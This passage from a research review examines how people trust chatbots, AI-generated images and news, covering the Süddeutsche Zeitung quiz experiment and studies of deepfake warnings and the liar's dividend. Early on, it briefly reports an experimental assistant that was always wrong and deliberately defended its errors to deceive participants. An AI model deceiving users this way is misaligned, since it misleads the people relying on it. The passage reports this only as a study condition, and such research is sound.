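Experiments 1 to 3 used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The adults in Experiment 4 were older and more varied, but they all received feedback, so the central finding about what happens without feedback comes only from students. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and five short conversations in one sitting are a poor guide to months of use.

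The choice of questions matters more. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people find hard, and participants got about 49% right, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. Even when they were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time, so their own knowledge was almost useless for checking the assistant.

Jones and colleagues also removed another clue, how often the assistant contradicted answers that people felt sure of, because Pescetelli and Yeung had found that people could use it to judge human advisers without feedback. Of the four earlier questions, participants had answered two confidently and correctly and two confidently and wrongly, so an always-right assistant and an always-wrong one each contradicted them twice. Outside the laboratory, if someone is right about 90% of the things they feel sure of, an always-wrong assistant would contradict them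 on nine out of ten such questions, and an always-right one on only one. The result therefore applies best to subjects that people know little about, which are also the subjects they most often want advice on.

An assistant that is always wrong should be far easier to detect than one whose error rate has risen from 5% to 10%, so people who miss it without feedback are unlikely to notice the smaller change. However, the always-wrong assistant was trying to deceive them, and its determined effort to defend its errors may have made them harder to notice than ordinary ones.

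Participants in these experiments also couldn't look anything up, as people using a chatbot at home can. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people that option. Each answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them, and a button next to it opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some people checked every answer and others never checked. The choice depended more on how much they trusted chatbots in general than on the answer in front of them, so the people who most needed to check did not necessarily do so.

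Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have affected it. They also found that searching the web did not predict higher accuracy, but they had chosen questions with misleading search results and taken the chatbot's wrong answers from those same results. Searching the web would probably work better on ordinary questions.

### What users say about hallucinations

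A hallucination is an answer from a language model that sounds plausible but is false. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how such errors had affected their trust in ChatGPT and similar systems. Of the 187 who used them, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one.

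Ryser and colleagues interpret this as calibration, because many respondents described trusting chatbots on trivial matters and checking them on important ones. But the survey didn't measure how often the chatbots were right, so it can't show whether anyone's trust matched the chatbots' accuracy. The 49% could include both people who already expected errors and people who had never noticed any. Of the users surveyed, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% were unsure.

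Half of these users seem to have lost some trust, whereas the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback kept relying on an assistant that was always wrong. Several things could explain the difference.

People can only report errors they noticed, and some errors are easier to notice than others. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students for examples of AI hallucinations. Nearly a quarter of the comments about specific problems concerned wrong or non-existent sources, which students discover when they try to find them. Many students said they recognised hallucinations because the answer was illogical or unexpected. These signs would not reveal an error that makes sense and has no fake reference. Surveys like this therefore record how people react to conspicuous errors, much as the experiments with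 feedback do.

The survey also gave respondents feedback by showing them an example of a hallucination, and at least two people seem to have lost trust immediately. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The chatbot had not changed, and its earlier answers had presumably seemed fine to this person at the time.

People's trust in an assistant may not match their reliance on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed the claims in an AI's answers to scholarly questions beside the evidence for them. They reported less trust in the AI than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance did not change significantly, though a study this small could have missed a modest change. Jones and colleagues found a milder gap in Experiment 2, where participants who got no feedback rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the other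 two but followed all three about equally. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents were similarly inconsistent, saying they always verified answers but also accepted summaries without question.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately, because a user may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly every study they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly. They also report that a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, with no example of one, did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

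### When people see the errors

The contrast with research on automated aids now looks less puzzling. People often trusted a machine too little after seeing it fail (algorithm aversion) but kept relying on it when they could not see it fail, and the same person could react in both ways.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) found that a short run of confident errors lowered people's trust in an AI system even after the errors stopped. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated system, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the truth. The questions rested on invented premises, so nobody could already know the answers. In one group, the system gave five confidently wrong answers after the first ten questions and then returned to normal.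 That group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in a group without the run of errors, and judged the answers correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Their bets stayed lower over the remaining 45 questions, although the system was by then as good as the other group's. This over-distrust came from errors that participants could not have noticed without being told the truth.

Visible errors don't always cause such a strong reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates they had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants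 priced the worst tool about right but undervalued the best one, so their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Some of their caution was reasonable, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and might do it badly.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Ragan, 2026) found that people who corrected a system's mistakes on tasks with a right answer trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. Presumably, correcting the mistakes kept people thinking about them. If so, people might trust an assistant that invites corrections less than a worse one that doesn't.

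How people react to a declining assistant should therefore depend partly on what they use it for. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial or dietary advice may take a long time to arrive, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. In contrast, programmers can usually tell when code doesn't work. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. After a lecture in which they first used it, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less. After a longer project, drops in trust were more common, though many students' trust kept rising. These drops came after students had had much more opportunity to see the tool's mistakes, but the study had no comparison group without feedback, so it can't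 show that failed code caused them.

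## The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment: less trust in news, more reading of a trusted paper

In most of the experiments so far, people had one adviser and had to decide how far to follow it. Newspaper readers, however, can choose between many sources. If they come to trust all of them less, they might read less news, or they might read more of whichever source they still think is best.

Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, expected readers to turn to the best source. "If something — let's say trustworthiness — becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable," he said in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. He and three colleagues tested this on readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. The paper broke the Panama Papers story and has about 285,000 online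 subscribers.

The experiment bore him out, at least for these readers. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, report that people who had just tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones trusted the news less, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* included. Yet they visited its website more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. (One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at the paper, which has an obvious commercial interest in this result.)

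### Two picture quizzes

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website visitors by pop-up window, to take a short quiz. The 17,199 participants each got one of two versions at random. In the AI quiz, readers saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and had to say whether AI had made the left picture, the right one, both or neither. The control group saw the same real photographs, each paired with the original that the researchers had altered to make the AI image, and had to name the countries where the pictures were taken. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at news pictures, but only those taking the AI quiz had to think about fakes.

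Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The control group got 88% right in its quiz. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 6, the average ratings were 4.7 for the AI quiz and 1.5 for the control group's quiz.

The readers probably also learned which of their answers were right. Among those who got none of the three AI questions right, 58% gave the quiz the highest difficulty rating, compared with 5% of those who got two right. Skill can't easily explain this gap, because the scores followed almost exactly the pattern that guessing would produce, and a lucky guess should not make a quiz feel easier unless the person learns that it was right.

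### A small loss of trust in every source

After the quiz, Campante and colleagues asked readers how problematic it is that anyone can now easily create and spread realistic disinformation. The AI quiz raised the average answer by 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, or 0.31 standard deviations. The control group already averaged about 5.5, so the average had little room to rise.

Besides *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, readers rated their trust in the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF (as a pair), the tabloid *Bild* and three social platforms. Trust fell in all of them, by more than chance would easily explain.

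| | Average trust in the control group (out of 3) | Effect of the AI quiz, in points | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| *Bild* | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |
| All six combined | – | −0.037 | −0.09 |

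These changes are small. The drop in trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* is equivalent to one reader in 50 moving down one step on the scale, and the drop for *Bild* is equivalent to one in 20 doing so.

The reported loss of trust differs between versions of the work. It is 0.1 standard deviations in the abstract of the first version (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) and 0.05 in the 2026 presentation. The regression results suggest that both figures are right, because the larger matches the combined index and the smaller matches the individual sources. People's average ratings across six sources vary less than their ratings of a typical single source, so a similar drop in points equals more standard deviations on the index.

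Whether the drop in trust was recalibration or over-distrust cannot be determined from the data, because the researchers did not measure how often each source was right. The quality of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did not change during the four-minute quiz, which suggests over-distrust. But readers may have overestimated how easily they, or a picture editor, could spot a fake, in which case trusting every outlet slightly less was a sensible correction.

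### More visits and fewer cancellations

Campante and colleagues linked the survey to browsing and subscription records for about 6,000 participants who had agreed to it. They compared each person's daily visits after the quiz with their daily visits in the three weeks before, then compared this change between the two groups. This method removes the effects of stable differences between readers and of busy news days, which both groups shared.

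Over the first three days, the AI quiz raised visits by 0.114 a day from an average of 4.7, an increase of about 2.5%, or one extra visit a day for every nine readers. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3% to 4.6%. The effect then faded, from 0.085 visits a day over the first five days to 0.063 over the next five and 0.033 in days 16 to 20. Only the first of these five-day periods showed a statistically significant difference.

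The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, the share still subscribing was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI group, according to the regression results (Campante and colleagues give 1.1 in their text). About 4.1% of the control group had cancelled, compared with 2.9% of the AI group, so the quiz reduced cancellations by a little under a third. The difference amounts to fewer than 40 people, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points.

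The timing is also a little odd. The effect on visits disappeared within about three weeks, but the gap in subscriptions kept widening until the fifth month. After two months the gap was 0.4 points, which could have been chance. Some delay makes sense, because people who decide to renew can't do so until their subscription comes up. It is less clear why the quiz would still be changing decisions in the fourth or fifth month, and part of the widening may be noise.

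Campante and colleagues estimate that the higher retention is worth €456,000 a year. A few dozen subscribers could not bring in that much, so the estimate must assume that the newspaper gives the quiz to its subscribers generally. They call the effects large for such a mild intervention, given that 80% of experiments in digital markets find no effect. But if most such experiments find no effect, a barely statistically significant result is also more likely to be a fluke.

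The quiz did not measurably change what readers said they would pay for a subscription. The average was about 21 (presumably euros a month), and the estimated effect was a fall of 0.09, well within the margin of error. This is compatible with the drop in cancellations, because only about one subscriber in 80 stayed because of the quiz. Even if each of them had come to value the paper at €10 more, the average would have risen by about 12 cents, too little for the survey to detect.

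### Other explanations for the extra visits

People might have gone back to the site because they enjoyed the AI quiz and wanted more of the same. Campante and colleagues found the same effect when they left out visits to survey pages, and when they left out everyone who took another survey afterwards. The extra visits did not come through social media, so readers sharing the quiz with friends can't explain them. Nor did readers click on more articles about AI. The control quiz might instead have put people off, but the AI group also visited more than a group of readers who had taken neither quiz. (The researchers did not assign those readers at random, so this comparison is weaker.)

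It is harder to exclude the possibility that doing badly at any quiz sends people back to the newspaper. Someone who fails a news quiz may feel poorly informed, whether or not the quiz involved AI. Within the control group, people who found their quiz hard did not visit the newspaper more than those who found it easy, which is some evidence against this. But only 7% of that group rated the quiz's difficulty at 4 or more out of 6, compared with 84% of the AI group. A control quiz that was as hard as the AI quiz but unrelated to AI would have been a better test.

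The AI quiz may also have advertised *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Because the paper ran the quiz, readers may have concluded that it takes fakes seriously and has people who can catch them. The control quiz came from the same paper but gave no such impression. If another organisation had run the AI quiz, it would be easier to tell whether readers were reacting to the danger of fakes or to the paper's apparent competence.

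### Which readers reacted

Campante (2025, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*) preregistered comparisons between heavy and light readers, between subscribers and other visitors, and between people who did well on the quiz and those who did badly, but did not predict which group in each pair would react more.

Over the first five days, visits rose by 0.26 a day among heavy readers, who averaged 11.5, with no detectable change among light readers, who averaged 0.35. An increase of 2.5% for a light reader would be less than a hundredth of a visit a day, too small to detect with a margin of error of about seven hundredths. The results therefore don't show that the quiz affected only people who were already devoted to the paper. Light readers became just as concerned about misinformation as heavy ones.

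The quiz had a larger effect on the concerns of people who usually read little about politics than on those of keen followers (0.37 against 0.24 standard deviations). Visits by the first group also rose more (3.4% against 0.9%), though that difference could easily be chance. This group also read more about politics and the economy. Perhaps keen followers already knew how good the fakes had become, so they learned less from the quiz.

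On every measure in the 2026 comparison, people who found their quiz hard reacted more than people who found it easy. Their concern rose by 0.31 points versus 0.08, their visits by 2.6% versus 0.5%, and their retention by 1.6 percentage points versus 0.7. Only the difference in concern is clearly larger than chance would produce. Campante and colleagues caution that they did not assign difficulty at random, so people who struggled may have differed in other ways.

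Reports of the first version emphasized this group more. In *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, a summary for a publishers' trade body, Price (2025) wrote that readers who struggled visited 4% more and would pay 3.5% more. The later estimate for visits is smaller, and the 2026 presentation gives no separate result for what these readers would pay.

### Why a less trusted paper can be worth more

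Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple economic model. It treats each outlet's reporting as the truth plus random error. The variance of this error measures how large the errors typically are, and readers want outlets with low variance. AI-generated misinformation raises an ordinary outlet's variance by Δ. A trustworthy outlet can keep some of this misinformation out by checking what it publishes, so its variance rises by only *α*Δ, where *α* is between 0 and 1.

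For example, suppose the noise has a variance of 1 at a good newspaper and 2 at a rival. AI adds noise with a variance of 2 at the rival, but the newspaper keeps out three quarters of that noise (*α* = 0.25), so its variance rises by only 0.5. Precision, one divided by the variance, measures how informative each outlet is.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the newspaper's noise | 1 | 1.5 |
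| Variance of the rival's noise | 2 | 4 |
| Newspaper's precision | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rival's precision | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Newspaper's precision ÷ rival's precision | 2 | 2.67 |

The newspaper has become less reliable, so its readers are right to trust it less. But it used to be twice as precise as the rival and is now 2.67 times as precise, because the rival's precision fell by a larger proportion. A reader who combined the two reports optimally would weight each by its precision, so the newspaper's weight would rise from 67% to 73%. In this model, reliance can rise while trust falls, because trust depends on how good a source is and reliance depends on how good it is compared with the alternatives.

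The newspaper's advantage doesn't always grow. Call the initial variances *v* for the newspaper and *u* for the rival. The newspaper's relative precision is *u* ÷ *v* at first and (*u* + Δ) ÷ (*v* + *α*Δ) afterwards. The second ratio is larger only if

*α* < *v* ÷ *u*.

In the example, the newspaper therefore has to keep out more than half of the new noise to increase its advantage. If it let three quarters in, its variance would rise to 2.5 and its advantage would shrink from 2 to 1.6. The amount of AI content affects how much the advantage changes, but not whether it grows or shrinks. The condition is stricter for better outlets. One that starts out ten times as precise as its rivals has to keep out more than 90% of the noise, because even a little noise raises a very low variance by a large proportion.

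In the example, both outlets become less reliable and only the newspaper's relative position improves. But the example leaves out what readers already believe, which AI doesn't degrade. If a reader has prior beliefs with a precision of 1 and combines them with both outlets, the best weight on the newspaper falls from 40% to 35%, because the reader's own opinion has become more reliable compared with the news. Whether misinformation increases the demand for good journalism therefore depends on what else people can rely on. Subscribers to a serious newspaper have presumably decided that their own opinions are not enough. Other people may abandon the news altogether.

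The survey partly supports the model. Trust in *Bild* and Instagram fell by about two and a half times as many points as trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, as one would expect if readers thought the paper was better at keeping out fakes. Trust in TikTok fell by about the same amount as trust in the paper, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

Campante and colleagues also extend the model so that outlets choose their prices and how much they spend on keeping misinformation out. In this version, better outlets invest more in checking, and more misinformation generally leads to more investment. Trustworthy outlets can raise their prices and still sell more, while the others have to cut theirs. The experiment did not test these predictions directly. It found no change in readers' willingness to pay, so there is no sign yet that a paper could charge more.

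### Loyal readers and a hard quiz

Of the people who took the quizzes, 94% were subscribers. Their average trust in the paper was 2.9 out of 3, and about half were 60 or older. They already paid for and trusted a newspaper, so they had an obvious source to turn to when the quiz unsettled them. The experiment provides little evidence about people who have no such source. Only 1,004 participants were not subscribers, and the 2026 presentation does not report their results separately.

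The trust scale was also too coarse for readers like these. Someone whose trust in the paper fell from complete to very high might still have chosen the top answer, so the true loss of trust could be somewhat larger than the survey measured.

Other audiences may react differently. *It's All Fake News!* (Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 637 people, found that perceiving misinformation in traditional and social media made people *less* inclined to get news from those media or from AI. This does not contradict the German result, because these participants thought about false information in the news media, whereas the German readers learned only that AI images are hard to spot. The experiment also measured intentions rather than behaviour. In the model, a warning that persuades readers that their own paper lets many fakes through raises their estimate of *α*, and the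 paper loses its advantage.

Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* found that even people who distrust the news reported higher trust, and more willingness to return to a news organisation, after seeing one example of content that explains AI. But Trusting News helps newsrooms build trust, so it may have an interest in this result, and people's stated willingness to return is weaker evidence than the visits recorded in Germany.

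The quiz also differed from how people usually come across AI slop. The researchers made their fakes by altering real news photographs, and readers knew to look for them. Much of the slop in a social media feed is easier to recognise, and people miss the convincing slop because nobody tells them to look for it. The students in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback are probably a better guide to what happens when people miss it.

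The German experiment also tested how readers respond to bad news about the internet in general, while the quality of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself stayed the same. The results should therefore not reassure a publisher that fills its own pages with low-quality AI text, because it would be giving up the low *α* on which its advantage depends.

### The follow-up and a larger trial

A second survey in February 2026 found no lasting effect on attitudes. The estimated difference in concern about misinformation was −0.02 points, compared with the original rise of 0.22, and none of the differences in trust was statistically significant. Campante and colleagues describe the 1,683 respondents as a different sample from the original one.

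The result is fairly convincing for concern, because an effect of the original size lies far outside the margin of error, but less convincing for trust. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* averaged 2.997 out of 3, so nearly everyone gave the top answer and there was almost no variation for the quiz to explain. For the other sources, the survey was too small to rule out a loss of trust as large as the original one.

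The team has since run a much larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). The plan was to divide about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers into three groups. One group would get an email linking to an article, with a quiz, on how to recognise deepfake videos. Another would get an email linking to an unrelated article, and the third would get no email. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the deepfake article from the effect of getting an email from the newspaper. The trial took place in late September 2025 and the registry lists it as completed, but no results seem to be public.

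This design is closer to what a newspaper could do routinely, since it offers readers help with spotting fakes instead of just showing them that they can't. But it might work less well, because readers who become good at spotting deepfakes may feel less need for a newspaper to do it for them.

With 50,000 people in each group, the margin of error for cancellations should be roughly 0.2 percentage points, about a quarter of what it was in the first experiment. But many people don't open emails from newspapers. If a third of the recipients read the article and reacted as strongly as the readers in the first experiment, retention in the whole group would rise by about 0.4 points, which is large enough to detect. If only a tenth read it, the rise would be about 0.1 points, which is probably too small to detect.

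## Warnings about fake content and the doubt they cast on true content

Readers who took the AI picture quiz in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment came to trust every news source slightly less, but Campante and colleagues did not then ask them to judge individual stories. Warier readers might reject only the fakes or reject accurate reports too. Other researchers have tested this by giving people a warning or lesson about fake content and then showing them true and false items.

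### Two short videos about generative AI

In November 2023, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups (*Echoes of Doubt*, 2025). One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news article and photograph of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video in which the same tools produced a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The control group watched no video.

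Tulin and colleagues call these videos literacy interventions, but neither included tips for spotting AI-generated content. The first was more like the warnings in news reports.

All participants then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture. Four were real, and four were false and made with AI. For each item, participants answered yes or no to "Did the depicted event ever occur?" A participant who suspected that AI had illustrated a real event could therefore still say yes. A pre-test had removed items that were too easy, and participants found the rest hard. Across all groups, they judged 46% of the items genuine.

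People who saw the Putin video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than the control group, an increase in probability of about 4 percentage points. The effect did not differ detectably between true and false items (p = 0.82), so people rejected more of both, by roughly the same amount.

After the art video, the odds were 11% higher, which could be due to chance. The two video groups also did not differ reliably from each other, so it is unclear whether people reacted to the talk of disinformation or just to seeing what AI can do. Their written comments suggest that the video's subject mattered. Most people who saw the Putin video said that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore", while most who saw the art video were not worried.

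### Better discrimination or a stricter threshold

Researchers can use signal detection theory to test whether a warning made people better at telling true content from false or only made them less willing to believe anything.

Let *H* be the share of false items that a person calls fake, and *F* the share of true items that the person calls fake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination (*d′*) and bias (*c*) are then

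*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) ÷ 2.

A *d′* of 0 means the person cannot tell true from false at all. A negative *c* means the person leans towards calling things fake.

Tulin and colleagues report an average *d′* of 0.12 and *c* of −0.07 in the control group, and 0.14 and −0.22 in the group that saw the Putin video. We can convert these back to percentages using *z*(*H*) = *d′* ÷ 2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d′* ÷ 2 − *c*. For the Putin group, *z*(*H*) is 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29, or 61%, and *z*(*F*) is −0.07 + 0.22 = 0.15, or 56%. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the video had raised *H* by the same amount only by improving discrimination.

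| | No video | Putin video | Better discrimination only (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| False items called fake | 55% | 61% | 61% |
| True items called fake | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The last two columns show the same figure for false items but different figures for true ones, and the real figures suggest a stricter threshold.

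The percentages exaggerate the change. Each person judged only four items of each kind, so some called all or none of them fake, and these extreme scores distort the averages. The rise of about 4 points implied by the odds is a better estimate.

The evidence for even that rise is weaker than it first appears. The analysis that found it (p = 0.019) treated about 7,000 judgments as independent, although each person made eight of them and some people are simply more suspicious than others. When Tulin and colleagues compared the three groups using one bias score per person, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Judging from the confidence intervals, a direct comparison of the Putin group with the control group would be borderline. (The art group's *d′* appears as 0.52, outside its own confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.38, and is presumably a misprint for something near 0.2.)

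If the rise is real, it did no net harm in this experiment because half of the items were false. If 5% of news were unreliable, the share Acerbi and colleagues took as typical, the same shift would lead to about 3 fewer correct judgments in every 100.

### Earlier experiments with deepfakes and warnings

Tulin and colleagues followed up several years of similar findings. In one early experiment, published in 2020, researchers at Loughborough University showed each of 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated video of a real person) in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The two shorter versions ended with the insult. The full version then revealed that the comedian Jordan Peele was impersonating Obama.

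The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by that name. About 16% of people who saw a shortened version said yes, compared with 17% of those who saw the full version with the reveal, so leaving out the reveal did not deceive more people. But it left more of them unsure, with about 36% answering "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full version.

People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. But the short cuts made only about another 8.5% of people unsure, so the effect on average trust was only about 0.015 points (0.085 × 0.175), equivalent to one person in 67 moving down one step. The researchers controlled for people's earlier trust in such news, but they could not assign uncertainty at random, so even this small effect may partly reflect other differences between people.

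In that experiment, telling people that a particular video was fake made them less uncertain, but a general warning seems to make people more uncertain. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned viewers, in a message above some political videos, that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched either a real recording of an actor playing a politician or a deepfake of that recording. The politician wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine.

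On a seven-point scale, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the warning helped people tell fake video from real.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise would have surprised many of them. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so people knew less about him than if they had watched the clip without the warning.

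The clip was real, so this distrust was misplaced, but someone who sees a warning about deepfakes directly above a video may reasonably take it as a hint about that video. People usually hear about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a suspicious clip, and Ternovski and colleagues caution that the effect may fade in that time.

In 2022, another team tested a broader set of measures on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All participants except a control group saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. The researchers tested the usual version of each measure and one they had redesigned to cause less suspicion. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements.

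In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a four-point scale. Four of the six also reduced belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks improved discernment. In Poland, four versions reduced belief in true statements, and the usual news coverage of misinformation worsened discernment. In Hong Kong, where the participants were younger, no version had a statistically significant effect on either kind of belief. The redesigned versions did no better than the usual ones.

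Most of these measures did not change how much people said they trusted journalists, scientists and other institutions. This is the reverse of Altay and colleagues' result, in which trust fell but ratings of headlines did not. A survey that measures only trust would not detect the doubt that warnings can cause. In the American part of the 2022 experiment, both the doubt and the benefits had disappeared a week later, but people who hear such warnings every week may not have time to recover.

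### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, anyone embarrassed by a true story or recording, such as a politician, can benefit by dismissing it as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether this works in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real report of an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response or a false claim, attributed to the politician, that the report was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote these claims and told participants so afterwards. The table shows how much each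 claim raised support for the politician, compared with no response.

| | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text reports, four experiments combined | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.21 standard deviations |
| Video, February 2021 | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no detectable effect | 0.14 standard deviations |

The gains for text reports were large enough to matter in an election. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read no response from the politician said they would not support him or her, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat less opposed to the politician.

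The evidence is less clear that the claims worked by making people doubt the story. In the last experiment, 44% of people who read no response from the politician believed that he or she had made the remark, compared with about 36% of those who read either claim. Earlier experiments found no such drop, but their question was vaguer. Schiff and colleagues suggest that some people may simply like a politician who stands up to the media.

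It is also uncertain how much the dividend depends on modern fakes. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may have become more effective now that people expect fakes, but the experiment could not test this.

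The results for video are more reassuring. They need not conflict with those of Ternovski and colleagues, whose warning did make people doubt real videos, because that warning did not come from the person in the video, who would have had an obvious motive to lie. The two teams also measured different things, and a viewer who suspects that a video is fake may still think less of the politician in it.

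It is unclear how long video will keep this advantage. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and the only successful claim against a video came in the later experiment. Schiff and colleagues mention growing awareness of deepfakes as one possible reason, along with the partisan mood just after the 2022 elections and differences between the samples.

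Since then, political deepfakes have become much more common. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts, with a tiny label marking it as AI-generated. Voters who have seen campaigns publish such videos have more reason to believe a politician who calls a recording fake, so the null results from 2021 and 2022 may no longer hold.

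### Lessons that improve discrimination

Some researchers think better teaching can avoid these side effects. The best-known approach, psychological inoculation, shows people a small amount of manipulative content and explains the technique behind it, often through a game or short video. An early re-analysis of five studies of two such games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, used signal detection methods and found that players called more items false, both true and false ones, but didn't get better at telling them apart.

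*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger set of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* calls this "a direct rebuttal" of the earlier re-analysis.

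The dispute is not over, because another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling reliable items from unreliable ones. These two large analyses may disagree because they used different test items. Inoculation teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques, so it should help most when the unreliable items use those techniques and the reliable ones don't. It should help much less with a false report in calm, neutral prose, which a language model can write as easily as any other kind. If this is right, both analyses could be correct about the items they covered, and the less favourable one would be the better guide to AI slop.

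Another approach is to let people practise. In *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026) had people sort headlines into true and false and told them immediately whether they were right. The team includes both critics who re-analysed the two games. In the first of three experiments, with 214 people, practice improved discernment, although the evidence was weak in a Bayesian analysis. The result fits what Jones and colleagues found with chatbots, where people learned which advisers to believe only if they got feedback.

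Lessons can also draw attention to reliable news. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* reports an experiment in the Netherlands and Belgium that tested messages about fake news, reliable news or both. All three made people more resistant to misinformation without lowering their trust in accurate news, and the combined message raised the perceived accuracy of accurate articles. But in the 2022 experiment, one of the redesigned measures taught people to recognise balanced reporting and still reduced belief in true statements in both the United States and Poland.

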